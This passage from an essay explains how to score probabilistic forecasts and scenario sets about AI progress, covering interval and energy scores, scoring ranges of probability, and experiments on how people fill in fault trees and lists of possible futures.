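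Their remedy is to train a model to report a full probability distribution and then work out the best six guesses for each metric. An existing model adapted in this way achieved state-of-the-art results on every metric of Waymo's motion prediction benchmark. The older measures remain in use, and *Recover to Predict* (2026) reports best-of-K errors, the Brier-style variant and the 2-metre miss rate. Scenario writers could copy the remedy by first collecting probabilities over the whole scale and then choosing the scenarios to illustrate.

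### Letting the nearest branch win

An evaluator can also use nearness to decide which branch occurred, rather than to measure the error. The evaluator counts the closest branch as the outcome and applies the Brier or log score as usual. Asking judges which scenario was "best matching" follows the same rule, except that the judges' votes determine which branch is closest.

This rule does create a partition, apart from ties. With branches at 4, 16 and 64 hours, the boundaries are at 8 and 32 hours, halfway between the branches on the doubling scale. Outcomes below 8 hours count as slow, those between 8 and 32 hours as moderate, and those above 32 hours as rapid.

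However, the new rule changes what the probabilities mean. A gave 0.25 to the rapid future as described, but the rule scores that 0.25 as the probability that the outcome will be nearer to this future than to the other two. That is a much weaker claim, and A might have given it 0.40. The rule is fair only if forecasters know about it when they give their probabilities.

Each branch's meaning also depends on its neighbors. If someone adds a branch at 256 hours, an outcome of 200 hours no longer counts as "rapid", even though the description of "rapid" hasn't changed. Measuring in plain hours moves the boundaries to 10 and 40, so a 9-hour outcome changes from moderate to slow.

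Forecaster B does worst, because a residual branch has no position and can never be the nearest. B's 0.20 never earns credit, so B's best report for "none of these" is zero, just as when an evaluator voids surprises without rescaling. To fix this, the evaluator can borrow a cutoff from the miss rate, setting a maximum distance in advance, say one doubling, and counting anything farther from every branch as "none of these". Outcomes below 2 hours or above 128 hours would then go to the residual branch, and B would get credit for a 256-hour surprise.

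### Several quantities at once

A single scale can't describe a mixture, such as AI that is excellent at software and poor at physical work. The *energy score* extends the CRPS to several quantities by replacing distance along a line with straight-line distance in a space that has one dimension for each quantity:

Energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

In the energy score, X, X′ and y are lists of numbers, and ‖X − y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Its general version raises each distance to a power between 0 and 2. With one quantity and a power of 1, it is the CRPS.

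Suppose every branch predicts the same task length for software and physical work. AI can do 4-hour tasks of both kinds in the slow future, 16-hour tasks in the moderate one and 64-hour tasks in the rapid one. An optimist gives these futures probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and a pessimist gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. In 2030, AI can do 64-hour software tasks but only 8-hour physical tasks. The optimist scores 1.95 and the pessimist 2.51, so the optimist did better, because lower scores are better. But an evaluator who thinks physical work matters more might double the distances on that dimension. The optimist would then score 3.42 and the pessimist 2.66, so the pessimist would have done better.

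No formula can supply these weights. Waymo's engineers also had to weigh different kinds of error, since a forecast can get a car's lane or its speed wrong. They set separate thresholds for sideways and forward errors, and made both depend on the vehicle's speed and on how far ahead the forecast extends.

The scale within one dimension can reverse a ranking too. Take software alone, and suppose AI manages 24-hour tasks.

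| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS measured in doublings | 0.62 | 1.21 |
| CRPS measured in hours | 15.8 | 11.2 |

On the doubling scale, 24 hours is nearer to 64 than to 4. Measured in hours, it is nearer to 4, so the optimist's 0.60 on the 64-hour branch becomes a large error. Both forecasts and the outcome are the same in the two rows.

The energy score also has a limitation that matters for scenario sets, which are often meant to show which developments go together. Pic and colleagues cite simulations in which the energy score was more sensitive to errors in the average than to errors in how the quantities depend on each other, and lost power as the number of quantities grew. The variogram score, an alternative, is based directly on the differences between pairs of quantities. The optimist and the pessimist would get the same bad variogram score, because neither expected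 any gap between software and physical work. But the variogram score can't detect a forecast that is too high by the same amount on everything, so evaluators need to pair it with another score.

### Should a near miss count at all?

Some statisticians think a score should depend only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Such scores are called *local*. The log score is local, and when there are three or more possible outcomes, it is essentially the only strictly proper score that is. The Brier score, the RPS, the CRPS and the energy score are non-local.

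One argument for local scores is that a non-local score such as the CRPS can rank two forecasts differently depending on the scale of measurement. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives the example of wind power, which depends on the cube of wind speed. For two forecasts of the same wind, there is a range of observed speeds at which the CRPS ranks one first if the evaluator measures speed and the other first if the evaluator measures power. The difference between two log scores stays the same under any smooth one-to-one change of scale. With a short list of branches, though, the log score still depends on another arbitrary choice, which is where the evaluator draws the boundaries between them.

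Du also argues that distance-based scores can reward a forecast that ruled out what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.50 each to slow and rapid progress and nothing to moderate, while another gives 0.20 to moderate and 0.80 to rapid. If progress turns out to be moderate, with 16-hour tasks, the first forecaster has a CRPS of 1.00 and the second 1.28. The first forecaster gets the better (lower) score despite having given the actual outcome zero probability.

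This result is consistent with statisticians' description of the CRPS as "sensitive to distance", because the phrase has a narrow technical meaning. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition from earlier work, in which one forecast is more distant than another only if it puts its probability at least as far from the outcome on both sides. Here the first forecaster is farther away below the outcome and the second is farther away above it, so sensitivity to distance doesn't guarantee either of them a better score. Du points out that sensitivity in this sense is not the same as rewarding high probabilities on values near the outcome.

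Football forecasts have led to a similar argument, since a draw lies between a home win and an away win. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, responds to Constantinou and Fenton, who recommended the RPS for football forecasts. In one of their examples, the home team wins. The first forecast gave 0.57 to a home win, 0.33 to a draw and 0.10 to an away win, and the second gave 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The first has the better RPS, although it gave less probability to the actual result. Constantinou and Fenton consider this correct because the first forecast was more "indicative of a home win". Wheatcroft replies that nobody can tell from a single match which forecast was better. The ranking also reverses if the first forecaster moves just 0.03 from the draw to the away win.

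Wheatcroft therefore tested how many matches each score needs to identify a forecaster who knows the true probabilities when a rival does not. The log score generally needed the fewest, both in simulations of the five examples and in a larger simulation based on bookmakers' odds for 39,343 real matches. Its advantage was clearest when the two forecasters differed only slightly, and the choice of score mattered little when they differed a lot.

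These results support using the log score when there are many questions and one forecaster is exactly right. Forecasts of AI in 2030 involve few questions, and probably no forecaster will be exactly right. Wheatcroft leaves open which score is best when every forecaster is somewhat wrong, and notes that different proper scores will then often give different rankings.

Philosophers of science have long tried to define *truthlikeness*, the sense in which one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Douven argues that a fair assessment of probabilities should sometimes take it into account. If the three colleagues had been predicting which of three candidates would win an election, there would be no reason to rank David above Emma, because neither losing candidate is closer to the winner. With exam grades there is a reason, because some grades are closer to the actual grade than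 others. On this view, no single score is right for every question, and an evaluator should use distance only where some outcomes are closer to each other than others.

Task lengths and many other measurable features of AI progress meet that condition. Forecasts of such quantities are often ranges instead of branches, and the interval score is a distance-based score for ranges. Whole scenarios meet the condition less clearly. A world in which governments ban advanced AI outside a few laboratories is not obviously closer to "slow" than to "rapid", and an evaluator who assigns it a distance is judging which differences matter. For that kind of surprise, B's residual branch needs fewer assumptions.

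## Scoring ranges of values and ranges of probability

Ranges of values and ranges of probability need to be scored differently. "In 2030, AI will manage software tasks of 2 to 6 hours" gives a range of values, and once someone has measured the task length, anyone can check whether it fell inside. "There is a 60 to 80% chance that AI will manage 4-hour tasks" gives a range of probability, which can't be checked this way because AI will either manage those tasks or fail to, and neither result lies inside or outside "60 to 80%". Statisticians have a good score for ranges of values, but several theorems show that no ordinary score can reward honest forecasts when they are ranges of probability.

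### Ranges of values

An evaluator can score a range of values if the forecaster also states its *coverage*, the probability that the outcome will fall inside. Statisticians write coverage as 1 − α, so an 80% band has an α of 0.2. The *interval score* is

Interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the band, and lower scores are better. For an 80% band, 2/α is 10, so an outcome one hour outside the band adds as much to the score as ten extra hours of width.

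Suppose AI turns out to manage 8-hour tasks. An 80% band of 2 to 6 hours scores its width, 4, plus 10 times the 2 hours by which it missed, for a total of 24. A band of 0 to 9 hours contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 9.

| Outcome | Band of 2 to 6 hours | Band of 0 to 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 9 |
| 6.5 hours | 9 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 24 | 9 |
| 12 hours | 64 | 39 |

The narrow band does better for any outcome between 1.5 and 6.5 hours, so it can narrowly miss and still win.

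The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising the top of an 80% band by one minute always adds a minute to the width, and it removes ten minutes of penalty if the outcome is above the band. The change therefore improves the expected score if the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 10. The best top is the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding, and by the same reasoning the best bottom is the value that it has a 10% chance of falling below. A forecaster who puts the whole 20% above the band has also given an honest 80% band, but can expect a worse score.

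*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) derives the same rule, on a different scale, from a general result by Gneiting and Raftery. It also describes a version that uses logarithms of the values. This version suits quantities that grow by doubling, and its score is the same whether the forecaster works in hours or minutes. But it can't score a band that starts at zero, such as 0 to 9 hours.

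As with the CRPS, the choice of scale can change which forecast scores better. If the outcome is 7 hours, a band of 2 to 6 hours scores 14 and a band of 8 to 16 hours scores 18, where lower is better. If time is measured in doublings instead of hours, the scores are 3.81 and 2.93, so the second band does better.

Greenberg lists several drawbacks of these scores for teaching people to forecast. An outcome at the very edge of a band gets the same score as one in the middle. The penalty for a single bad forecast has no limit. Forecasters who admit ignorance by giving a very wide band receive a very large penalty, even though the outcome falls inside it. Greenberg is willing to give up properness in a training app if that makes the scores easier to learn from, but an evaluator comparing forecasters has less reason to do so.

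When the outcome is a surprise, the interval score has a clear advantage over a list of branches. An 80% band leaves a 20% probability for outcomes outside it, much as forecaster B leaves 0.20 for "none of these". The score also penalizes a forecast more when the outcome falls far outside the band than when it falls just outside.

A single band gives no indication of where inside it the outcome is most likely to be. Forecasters can supply this by giving a median and several bands, which the evaluator combines into a *weighted interval score*, now a common measure for epidemic forecasts:

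Weighted interval score = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Here y is the outcome, m is the median, K is the number of bands and ISₖ is the interval score of band k. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in the penalty, so missing a band by an hour adds the same penalty for every band. Width counts for less in bands with higher coverage, which have to be wide.

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 4 hours, a 50% band of 3 to 5 hours and an 80% band of 2 to 6 hours. If the outcome is 8 hours, the median contributes 2. The 50% band has an interval score of 2 + 4 × 3 = 14 and contributes 3.5, and the 80% band contributes 2.4. The total is 7.9, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score of 3.16. A more cautious forecaster, who gives the same median but a 50% band of 2 to 6 hours and an 80% band of 0 to 9 hours, does better with 2.36. If the outcome is instead 4.5 hours, the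 first forecaster does better, with 0.46 against 0.86. As the number of evenly spaced bands grows, the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS.

This scoring works only if the forecaster states the coverage. When a person or a chatbot predicts only "2 to 6 hours", the evaluator has to guess α. If a rival predicted 0 to 18 hours, also without coverage, and the outcome is 8 hours, that guess can decide who wins.

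| Assumed coverage | 2 to 6 hours | 0 to 18 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 18 |
| 80% | 24 | 18 |
| 95% | 84 | 18 |

An evaluator could instead count only how often the outcome falls inside the band, but forecasters would then score best by giving bands wide enough to include almost any outcome, such as "between zero and a million hours".

### Ranges of probability

People who give a range of probability usually want to show how much evidence they have. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026) compares a statistician who has flipped a coin a hundred times with a pundit discussing a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both say the odds are 50:50, but the statistician is confident in that number and the pundit has no idea. A range such as "30 to 70%" would let the pundit show that uncertainty.

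One response is that the range adds nothing to the forecast, so the evaluator should score its midpoint. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) points out that if the probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 60% and 80%, the overall chance of the event is 70%. Defenders of ranges reply that the evidence may not justify weighting the values equally or in any other way. They represent the forecaster's belief as a set of probabilities, called a *credal set*, without ranking its members. For a yes-or-no event, this set is usually a range.

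Scoring such a range directly is hard. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 to 80% chance of rain, and the evaluator calculates the Brier score for each end of the range.

| Forecast and method | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| "70%" | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| "60 to 80%", average of the two ends | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| "60 to 80%", better of the two ends | 0.08 | 0.72 |

If the evaluator averages the scores of the two ends, the range scores 0.02 worse than a plain "70%" regardless of the weather, so forecasters who care about their score have a reason not to report ranges. If the evaluator takes the better of the two scores, forecasters have a reason to widen their ranges, and one who always says "0 to 100%" gets a perfect score of 0 every day.

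Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no other formula can solve this. Their theorem covers any rule that bases the score only on the report and the outcome and lets forecasters report any range, including a single number. A proper rule must make the honest report at least as good on average as every other report. Because the forecaster has no single probability for calculating that average, this must hold for every probability in the forecaster's range. A strictly proper rule must also make the honest report better than each alternative for at least one of those probabilities.

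The proof compares two forecasters:

1. The first knows nothing about the weather, so the honest report is "0 to 100%". A proper rule must make this report at least as good as "70%" for every probability of rain, and therefore when the probability is 70%.
2. The second believes that the chance of rain is exactly 70%. For this forecaster, "70%" must be at least as good as "0 to 100%" when the probability is 70%.
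3. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score at 70%. The second forecaster loses nothing by claiming total ignorance, so the rule is not strictly proper.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a proper rule has to give every forecast the same score. A report's expected score, plotted against the probability of rain, is a straight line because it is a weighted average of the score if it rains and the score if it stays dry. The line for "0 to 100%" is never worse than the line for "70%", and the two meet at 70%. Straight lines that meet in the middle of a graph without crossing must be the same line, so the two reports score the same whether or not it rains. The same argument applies to "30%" or "60 to 80%", but a proper rule can still penalize a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% that turns out to be wrong.

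Philosophers and statisticians had reached similar conclusions earlier, for scores that change smoothly with the report. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of this work, no such score can encourage honesty, reward calibration and ensure that no forecast is certain to score worse than another. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that a rule must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts outscore some ranges whatever happens, as "70%" beats "60 to 80%" in the first method above. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015) stressed that letting precise forecasts win in this way can reward false precision. Schoenfield (2017) found that a smooth rule either becomes trivial or fails to reward calibration in ordinary decisions.

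These results about scores don't show that it is irrational to hold a range of probabilities. The philosopher Konek argues that the lack of a score like the Brier score may be part of what it means to be imprecise. But an evaluator still needs a number to rank forecasters.

### Bringing in the decision-maker

The theorems assume that the forecaster knows nothing about how anyone will use the forecast. Two recent proposals drop this assumption.

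In 2024, Fröhlich and Williamson based the score on the loss of a cautious decision-maker who uses the forecast and judges each option by its worst expected result across the range. To illustrate this kind of rule, suppose a café owner must decide what share of the tables, a, to put under cover. The owner's loss, which is also the forecaster's score, is (1 − a)² if it rains and a² if it stays dry. A cautious owner covers 60% of the tables if the forecast chance of rain is "60 to 80%", and half of them if the forecast is any range that includes 50%.

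A forecaster can't do better by lying to this owner, so the rule is proper. But it is not strictly proper, because "50%", "40 to 60%" and "10 to 90%" all lead to the same decision and the same score. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a forecaster whose belief was 40 to 60%. We also learn little from this approach about readers who are not cautious. According to their summary, Fröhlich and Williamson found that good scores and good calibration can become conflicting goals once forecasts are ranges.

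Singh and colleagues let the decision-maker combine the probabilities in the range in other ways, such as acting on the midpoint. This doesn't help if the forecaster knows the method in advance. For example, an owner who always uses the midpoint will treat "40 to 60%" and "50%" alike. Singh and colleagues prove that the problem remains for any fixed method that never ranks one option above another that is better under every probability in the range.

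Their solution is to choose the method at random after the forecaster has reported. The owner draws a weight w between 0 and 1 and acts on the probability

w × (bottom of the range) + (1 − w) × (top of the range)

The forecaster knows how the owner will draw the weight but not what it will be, and uses the same weights to judge which report is best. Suppose the reported bottom differs from the forecaster's true belief by d₁ and the reported top by d₂. In the café example, misreporting adds (w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂)² to the expected loss. If every weight is equally likely, the average of this is

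(d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²) / 3

which is zero only when both ends are honest. With a fixed weight of one half, the two errors could cancel out.

This makes the rule strictly proper, but the incentive can be weak. A forecaster who believes 40 to 60% but reports "50%" raises the expected loss only from about 0.247 to 0.250. The method also makes the score depend partly on luck, and it requires a decision-maker willing to act on a randomly chosen weight, which a scenario set published for thousands of readers doesn't have.

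The random weight gives forecasters a reason to report their range honestly, but we can't tell from the weather whether the range was the right one. If it rains on exactly 70% of the days, a forecaster who says "70%" will still score better on average than one who says "60 to 80%", by 0.0033 in the café example. A ranking based on past results would therefore still tend to place the forecaster who gave the single number higher.

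For scenario sets, the simplest approach is to announce in advance that each range will be scored at its midpoint. If B gives "none of these" a range of 10 to 30%, the evaluator scores it as 20%, and B can describe the strength of the evidence in words. If the midpoints for all the branches don't sum to 1, B has to adjust them before the forecast closes. This leaves the width of the ranges unscored, but the theorems show that scoring width honestly is very hard anyway.

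### Leaving room for "I don't know"

Lawson, a weather researcher, replaces probabilities with *possibilities*. A possibility is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how compatible an outcome is with the evidence. Possibilities don't have to sum to 1. If the best-supported outcome gets only 0.55, the remaining 0.45 measures the forecaster's ignorance.

Lawson illustrates this with the US Storm Prediction Center's risk categories for severe weather: none, marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high. In one invented forecast, the evidence conflicts, and the six categories get possibilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.40, 0.55, 0.30 and 0. The outcome is "enhanced". In another, the forecaster gives 0.85 to "none", 0.10 to "marginal", 0.05 to "slight" and 0 to the rest, and the outcome is "moderate". Four of the scorecard's five measures first divide every possibility by the largest one, so that the largest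 becomes 1.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Hesitant and right | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of truth | Rescaled possibility of what happened | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Diffuseness | Average rescaled possibility over all categories | 0.439 | 0.196 |
| Support margin | Depth of truth minus diffuseness | 0.561 | −0.196 |
| Ignorance | 1 minus the largest original possibility | 0.45 | 0.15 |
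| Conditional necessity | 1 minus the largest rescaled possibility among the other categories | 0.273 | 0.00 |

The first forecaster ranked the right category highest, but the conditional necessity is low because "slight" was close behind. The second forecaster was wrong and admitted very little ignorance. A single score would hide these differences. Over many forecasts, an evaluator can also test whether a forecaster knows which cases are difficult by checking whether support margins are lower when stated ignorance is high.

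The scorecard is useful for diagnosis, but Lawson leaves open whether it is proper and lists deriving a proper measure as a remaining problem. Lawson argues that five linked measures are hard to game together. For example, giving every category a small minimum possibility slightly improves the support margin after a disaster but worsens it on ordinary days.

Used alone, however, the support margin would encourage exaggeration, as the linear score does. The margin's expected value rises steadily with the possibility assigned to any category that the forecaster thinks has more than a 1 in 6 chance, and falls with the possibility assigned to any category below that threshold. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting 1 for every category above the threshold and 0 for every category below it.

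Lawson also converts possibilities into probabilities so that evaluators can apply the log score. The conversion puts the ignorance into an extra "unsure" outcome and divides the rest among the categories in proportion to their possibilities. In the hesitant forecast, "enhanced" gets a probability of 0.209, for a log score of 1.57. Because "unsure" can never be the recorded outcome, the forecaster would have scored better by hiding the ignorance. Scaling up all the possibilities until the largest was 1 would have given "enhanced" a probability of 0.379, for a log score of 0.97. B has the same incentive to report zero for "none of these" when the evaluator always records the nearest branch as the outcome.

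This also limits how well the method can handle surprises. Lawson's conversion assumes that the outcome is always on the list, and Lawson notes that without this assumption, the evaluator would need to be able to count "unsure" as the correct answer. "Unsure" would then work like a residual branch, but it would still mean something different. B's 0.20 is a prediction that something else will happen, which can come true, whereas an ignorance of 0.20 describes the forecaster's evidence and is compatible with being sure that one of the listed outcomes will occur.

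### What coarse categories cost

Many organizations avoid stating a precise probability by using words instead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, US military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". According to Friedman and colleagues, the report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable.

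To find out how much such vagueness reduces accuracy, Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people gave numerical probabilities on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics. The researchers sorted the forecasts into a few categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. They did this with seven categories, to match a scale from "remote" to "almost certain"; with three, to match low, moderate and high confidence; and with two, to match phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is likely to be true.

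The table shows how much worse the Brier score became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, partly because their scores were so good to begin with. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 1% chance to something that doesn't happen. With two categories, the 1% becomes 25%, and the Brier score is 625 times as large. A few cases like this can greatly raise the average percentage loss, which reaches 562% for superforecasters with two categories, so the medians are more informative.

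Superforecasters also lost accuracy in the middle of the scale, where this effect is small. The researchers estimated that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories. People with one hour of training in probability could use more categories than those without it, while education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers took accuracy into account.

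Rounding to seven categories made ordinary forecasters almost no less accurate, and sometimes made them more accurate. When the researchers rounded everyone's most extreme forecasts into seven equal categories, the median Brier score improved by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%. Many people had been overconfident, and rounding made their forecasts less extreme.

The study probably understates the loss from using words, because it assumes that readers know the midpoint of each category, and Kennedy did not. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which the middle half of the numbers people attached to "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

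It is less clear how far the results apply to AI scenarios. Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that their data can't show whether such precision is useful in forecasts made several years ahead. For a prediction about 2030, the difference between 63% and 67% may mean nothing.

Small probabilities are a more serious concern, because residual branches often have them. On a scale of seven equal categories, a 2% and a 12% chance of "none of these" both round to about 7%. If the surprise happens, the original forecasts have log scores of 3.91 and 2.12, but the rounded forecasts both score 2.64, so the forecaster who gave the surprise six times the probability gets no credit for it.

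## Experiments on how people fill in a list of possibilities

People seldom estimate the probability of "none of these" well, even before rounding, which can add further error. Since the 1970s, psychologists have given different groups the same question with different lists of possible answers, and found that the probabilities people assign depend on the list. When a list omits a possibility, people give most of that possibility's probability to the remaining branches. When they imagine each branch in detail, their probabilities can add up to far more than 100%.

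### A car that will not start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches that listed specific causes, such as a faulty starter motor under the starting system. A seventh branch was called "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and to estimate how many delays each branch caused. The answers had to add up to 100.

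Other students saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned both groups that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, pruned | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned |
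|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | 0.410 | 0.483 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | 0.096 | 0.229 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Starting system | 0.195 | not shown | 0.108 | not shown |
| Ignition | 0.144 | not shown | 0.248 | not shown |
| Mischief | 0.051 | not shown | 0.025 | not shown |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.215 |

In the full tree, the students gave the last four branches a total of 0.468. The first pruned tree omitted three of those four, so the remaining one, "all other problems", should have received the full 0.468, but it received 0.140. A second pruned tree omitted the battery, fuel and engine branches instead, and "all other problems" received 0.227 when it should have received 0.611.

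In the first pruned tree, the students gave the missing probability to the named branches, which all grew by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6. They kept the relative sizes of the causes they could see and mostly forgot the rest. Forecaster A's probabilities relate to B's in the same way.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems" and the students 16%. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference may be due to chance.

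The researchers took the "should have" figures from other people's answers and did not check them against repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups gave inconsistent answers, but not that the group with the full tree was right.

People who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, so a scenario designer who removes branches can make the whole problem look smaller. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people assigned the two parts a larger total share than the single branch had received.

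### Why the leftovers get so little

The original explanation was *availability*, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Ignition" brings specific faults to mind, but "all other problems" doesn't. Slovic and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst that could happen.

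At least two other explanations are possible. People may file a missing cause under a branch still on the page, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery fault. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree and assume it includes everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the source of the tree seemed, and separately examined which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. Availability was the main problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse. Credibility explained none of the error, although people had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like. A scenario set published by a government might still inspire more trust than a diagram in an experiment.

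In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who listed many missing causes before giving probabilities gave less probability to "all other problems" than people who listed few. Thinking of many causes is hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few others existed. This complicates the availability explanation, which predicts that listing some of the missing causes first should help.

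Later experiments in the same paper found that this depends on knowledge. People who knew little about the subject were swayed by how hard the task felt, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. Asking for a long list may therefore help people who know the subject well but mislead those who don't, and it is unclear which group a forecaster of AI in 2030 belongs to. Even the more knowledgeable people in the first experiment, though less biased, gave the missing causes too little weight.

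People also make their bands too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that in experiments with 98% bands, 20 to 50% of the true values fall outside instead of 2%, and the interval score multiplies the size of each miss by 100. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each added a band meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven bands did.

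### Imagining every future in detail

Someone worried about leaving out possibilities might try to imagine as many futures as possible. Consultants sell such exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried one on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts considered ways Canada might break up and possible futures for the Japanese economy.

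According to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about this part of the book, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for the Canadian futures was 158%. Each story had become more believable (Quebec secedes, the Atlantic provinces stay close to Ontario, Alberta explores ties with the United States), but the experts had not lowered the other probabilities to compensate.

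Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who weigh many competing ideas. Foxes forecast better in most of his research, but they did worse in these experiments, especially when the subject was their own specialty. Hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd scenarios partly protected them. LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and that it grew as the scenarios became more detailed.

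This also creates a problem for scoring. If A multiplies every probability by 1.58, giving 0.47, 0.71 and 0.40, A's log score improves by 0.46 whichever branch occurs. An evaluator therefore has to make the probabilities sum to 1 before scoring them.

Rescaling does not remove the effect of the exercise. Suppose an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together and a 30% chance that it breaks up, and after the exercise gives 75% and 83%. These add up to 158%, and rescaling them to 100% gives 47% and 53%. The probabilities are now consistent, but the expert has gone from thinking a breakup unlikely to thinking it more likely than not. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, foxes tended to make this kind of correction, while hedgehogs tended to go back to their original numbers.

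Probabilities that total 158% are a mistake whatever happens, but how much the exercise harmed accuracy is less certain. *Mind Wide Open* reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and so became less accurate. LeCompte describes the evidence for this as limited, which seems right to me. Canada stayed together, so anything that raised the probability of a breakup was bound to worsen the scores. If Quebec had seceded, the same exercise might have improved them.

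### One theory for both errors

The students gave too little to what was missing, and Tetlock's experts gave too much to everything. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an explanation that covers both. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A against B is

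P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support. Splitting a description into its parts usually raises its total support, because each part is a reminder of more evidence. "Death from cancer, heart disease or some other natural cause" therefore seems more likely than "death from natural causes", although the two mean the same thing.

Suppose three futures each have one unit of support, but "one of the other two" has only one unit instead of the two those futures have when named separately. An expert who judges each future on its own then compares one unit with one unit and gives each future 50%, for a total of 150%. Tetlock's experts could give totals like this, but the students' answers had to add up to 100, so the extra probability on the named branches had to come out of "all other problems".

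The theory also gives a way to measure how much support the missing branches lost. In the full tree, the students' odds on the last four branches in the table against the first three were 0.88 (0.468 to 0.533). In the pruned tree, the odds on "all other problems" fell to 0.16. If the support for the named branches stayed the same, hiding three branches under a general label left the group with 19% of its earlier support. The second pruned tree also gives 19%, even though it hid different branches. For the mechanics, the figure is 35%.

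### The pull towards equal shares

A second explanation, suggested by Fox and Clemen (2005) in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, is that people start by giving every branch on the list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. For example, asking whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week suggests two cases and a starting probability of 1/2 for Sunday, while asking which day will be the hottest suggests seven cases and a starting probability of 1/7. Fox and Clemen call this effect of the number of branches *partition dependence*.

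One can write the idea as a weighted average:

Stated probability = λ × belief + (1 − λ) / n

Here n is the number of branches and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far people adjust. Suppose λ is 0.7 and someone believes that moderate AI progress has a probability of 0.45. On a list of three branches, they will give it 0.415. If the list splits moderate progress into two branches, for four in all, they will give those two a total of 0.465, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

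In five studies, Fox and Clemen found this bias both for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes drawing up such lists, still showed it.

A later preregistered replication supports the basic finding but suggests a smaller effect than early studies did. Ding and Feldman repeated four studies from a 2003 paper by Fox and Rottenstreich with 603 American participants. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports that most of the scenarios showed partition dependence. Of the effects Espinosa classifies, one was consistent with the original size, seven were smaller but in the same direction, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

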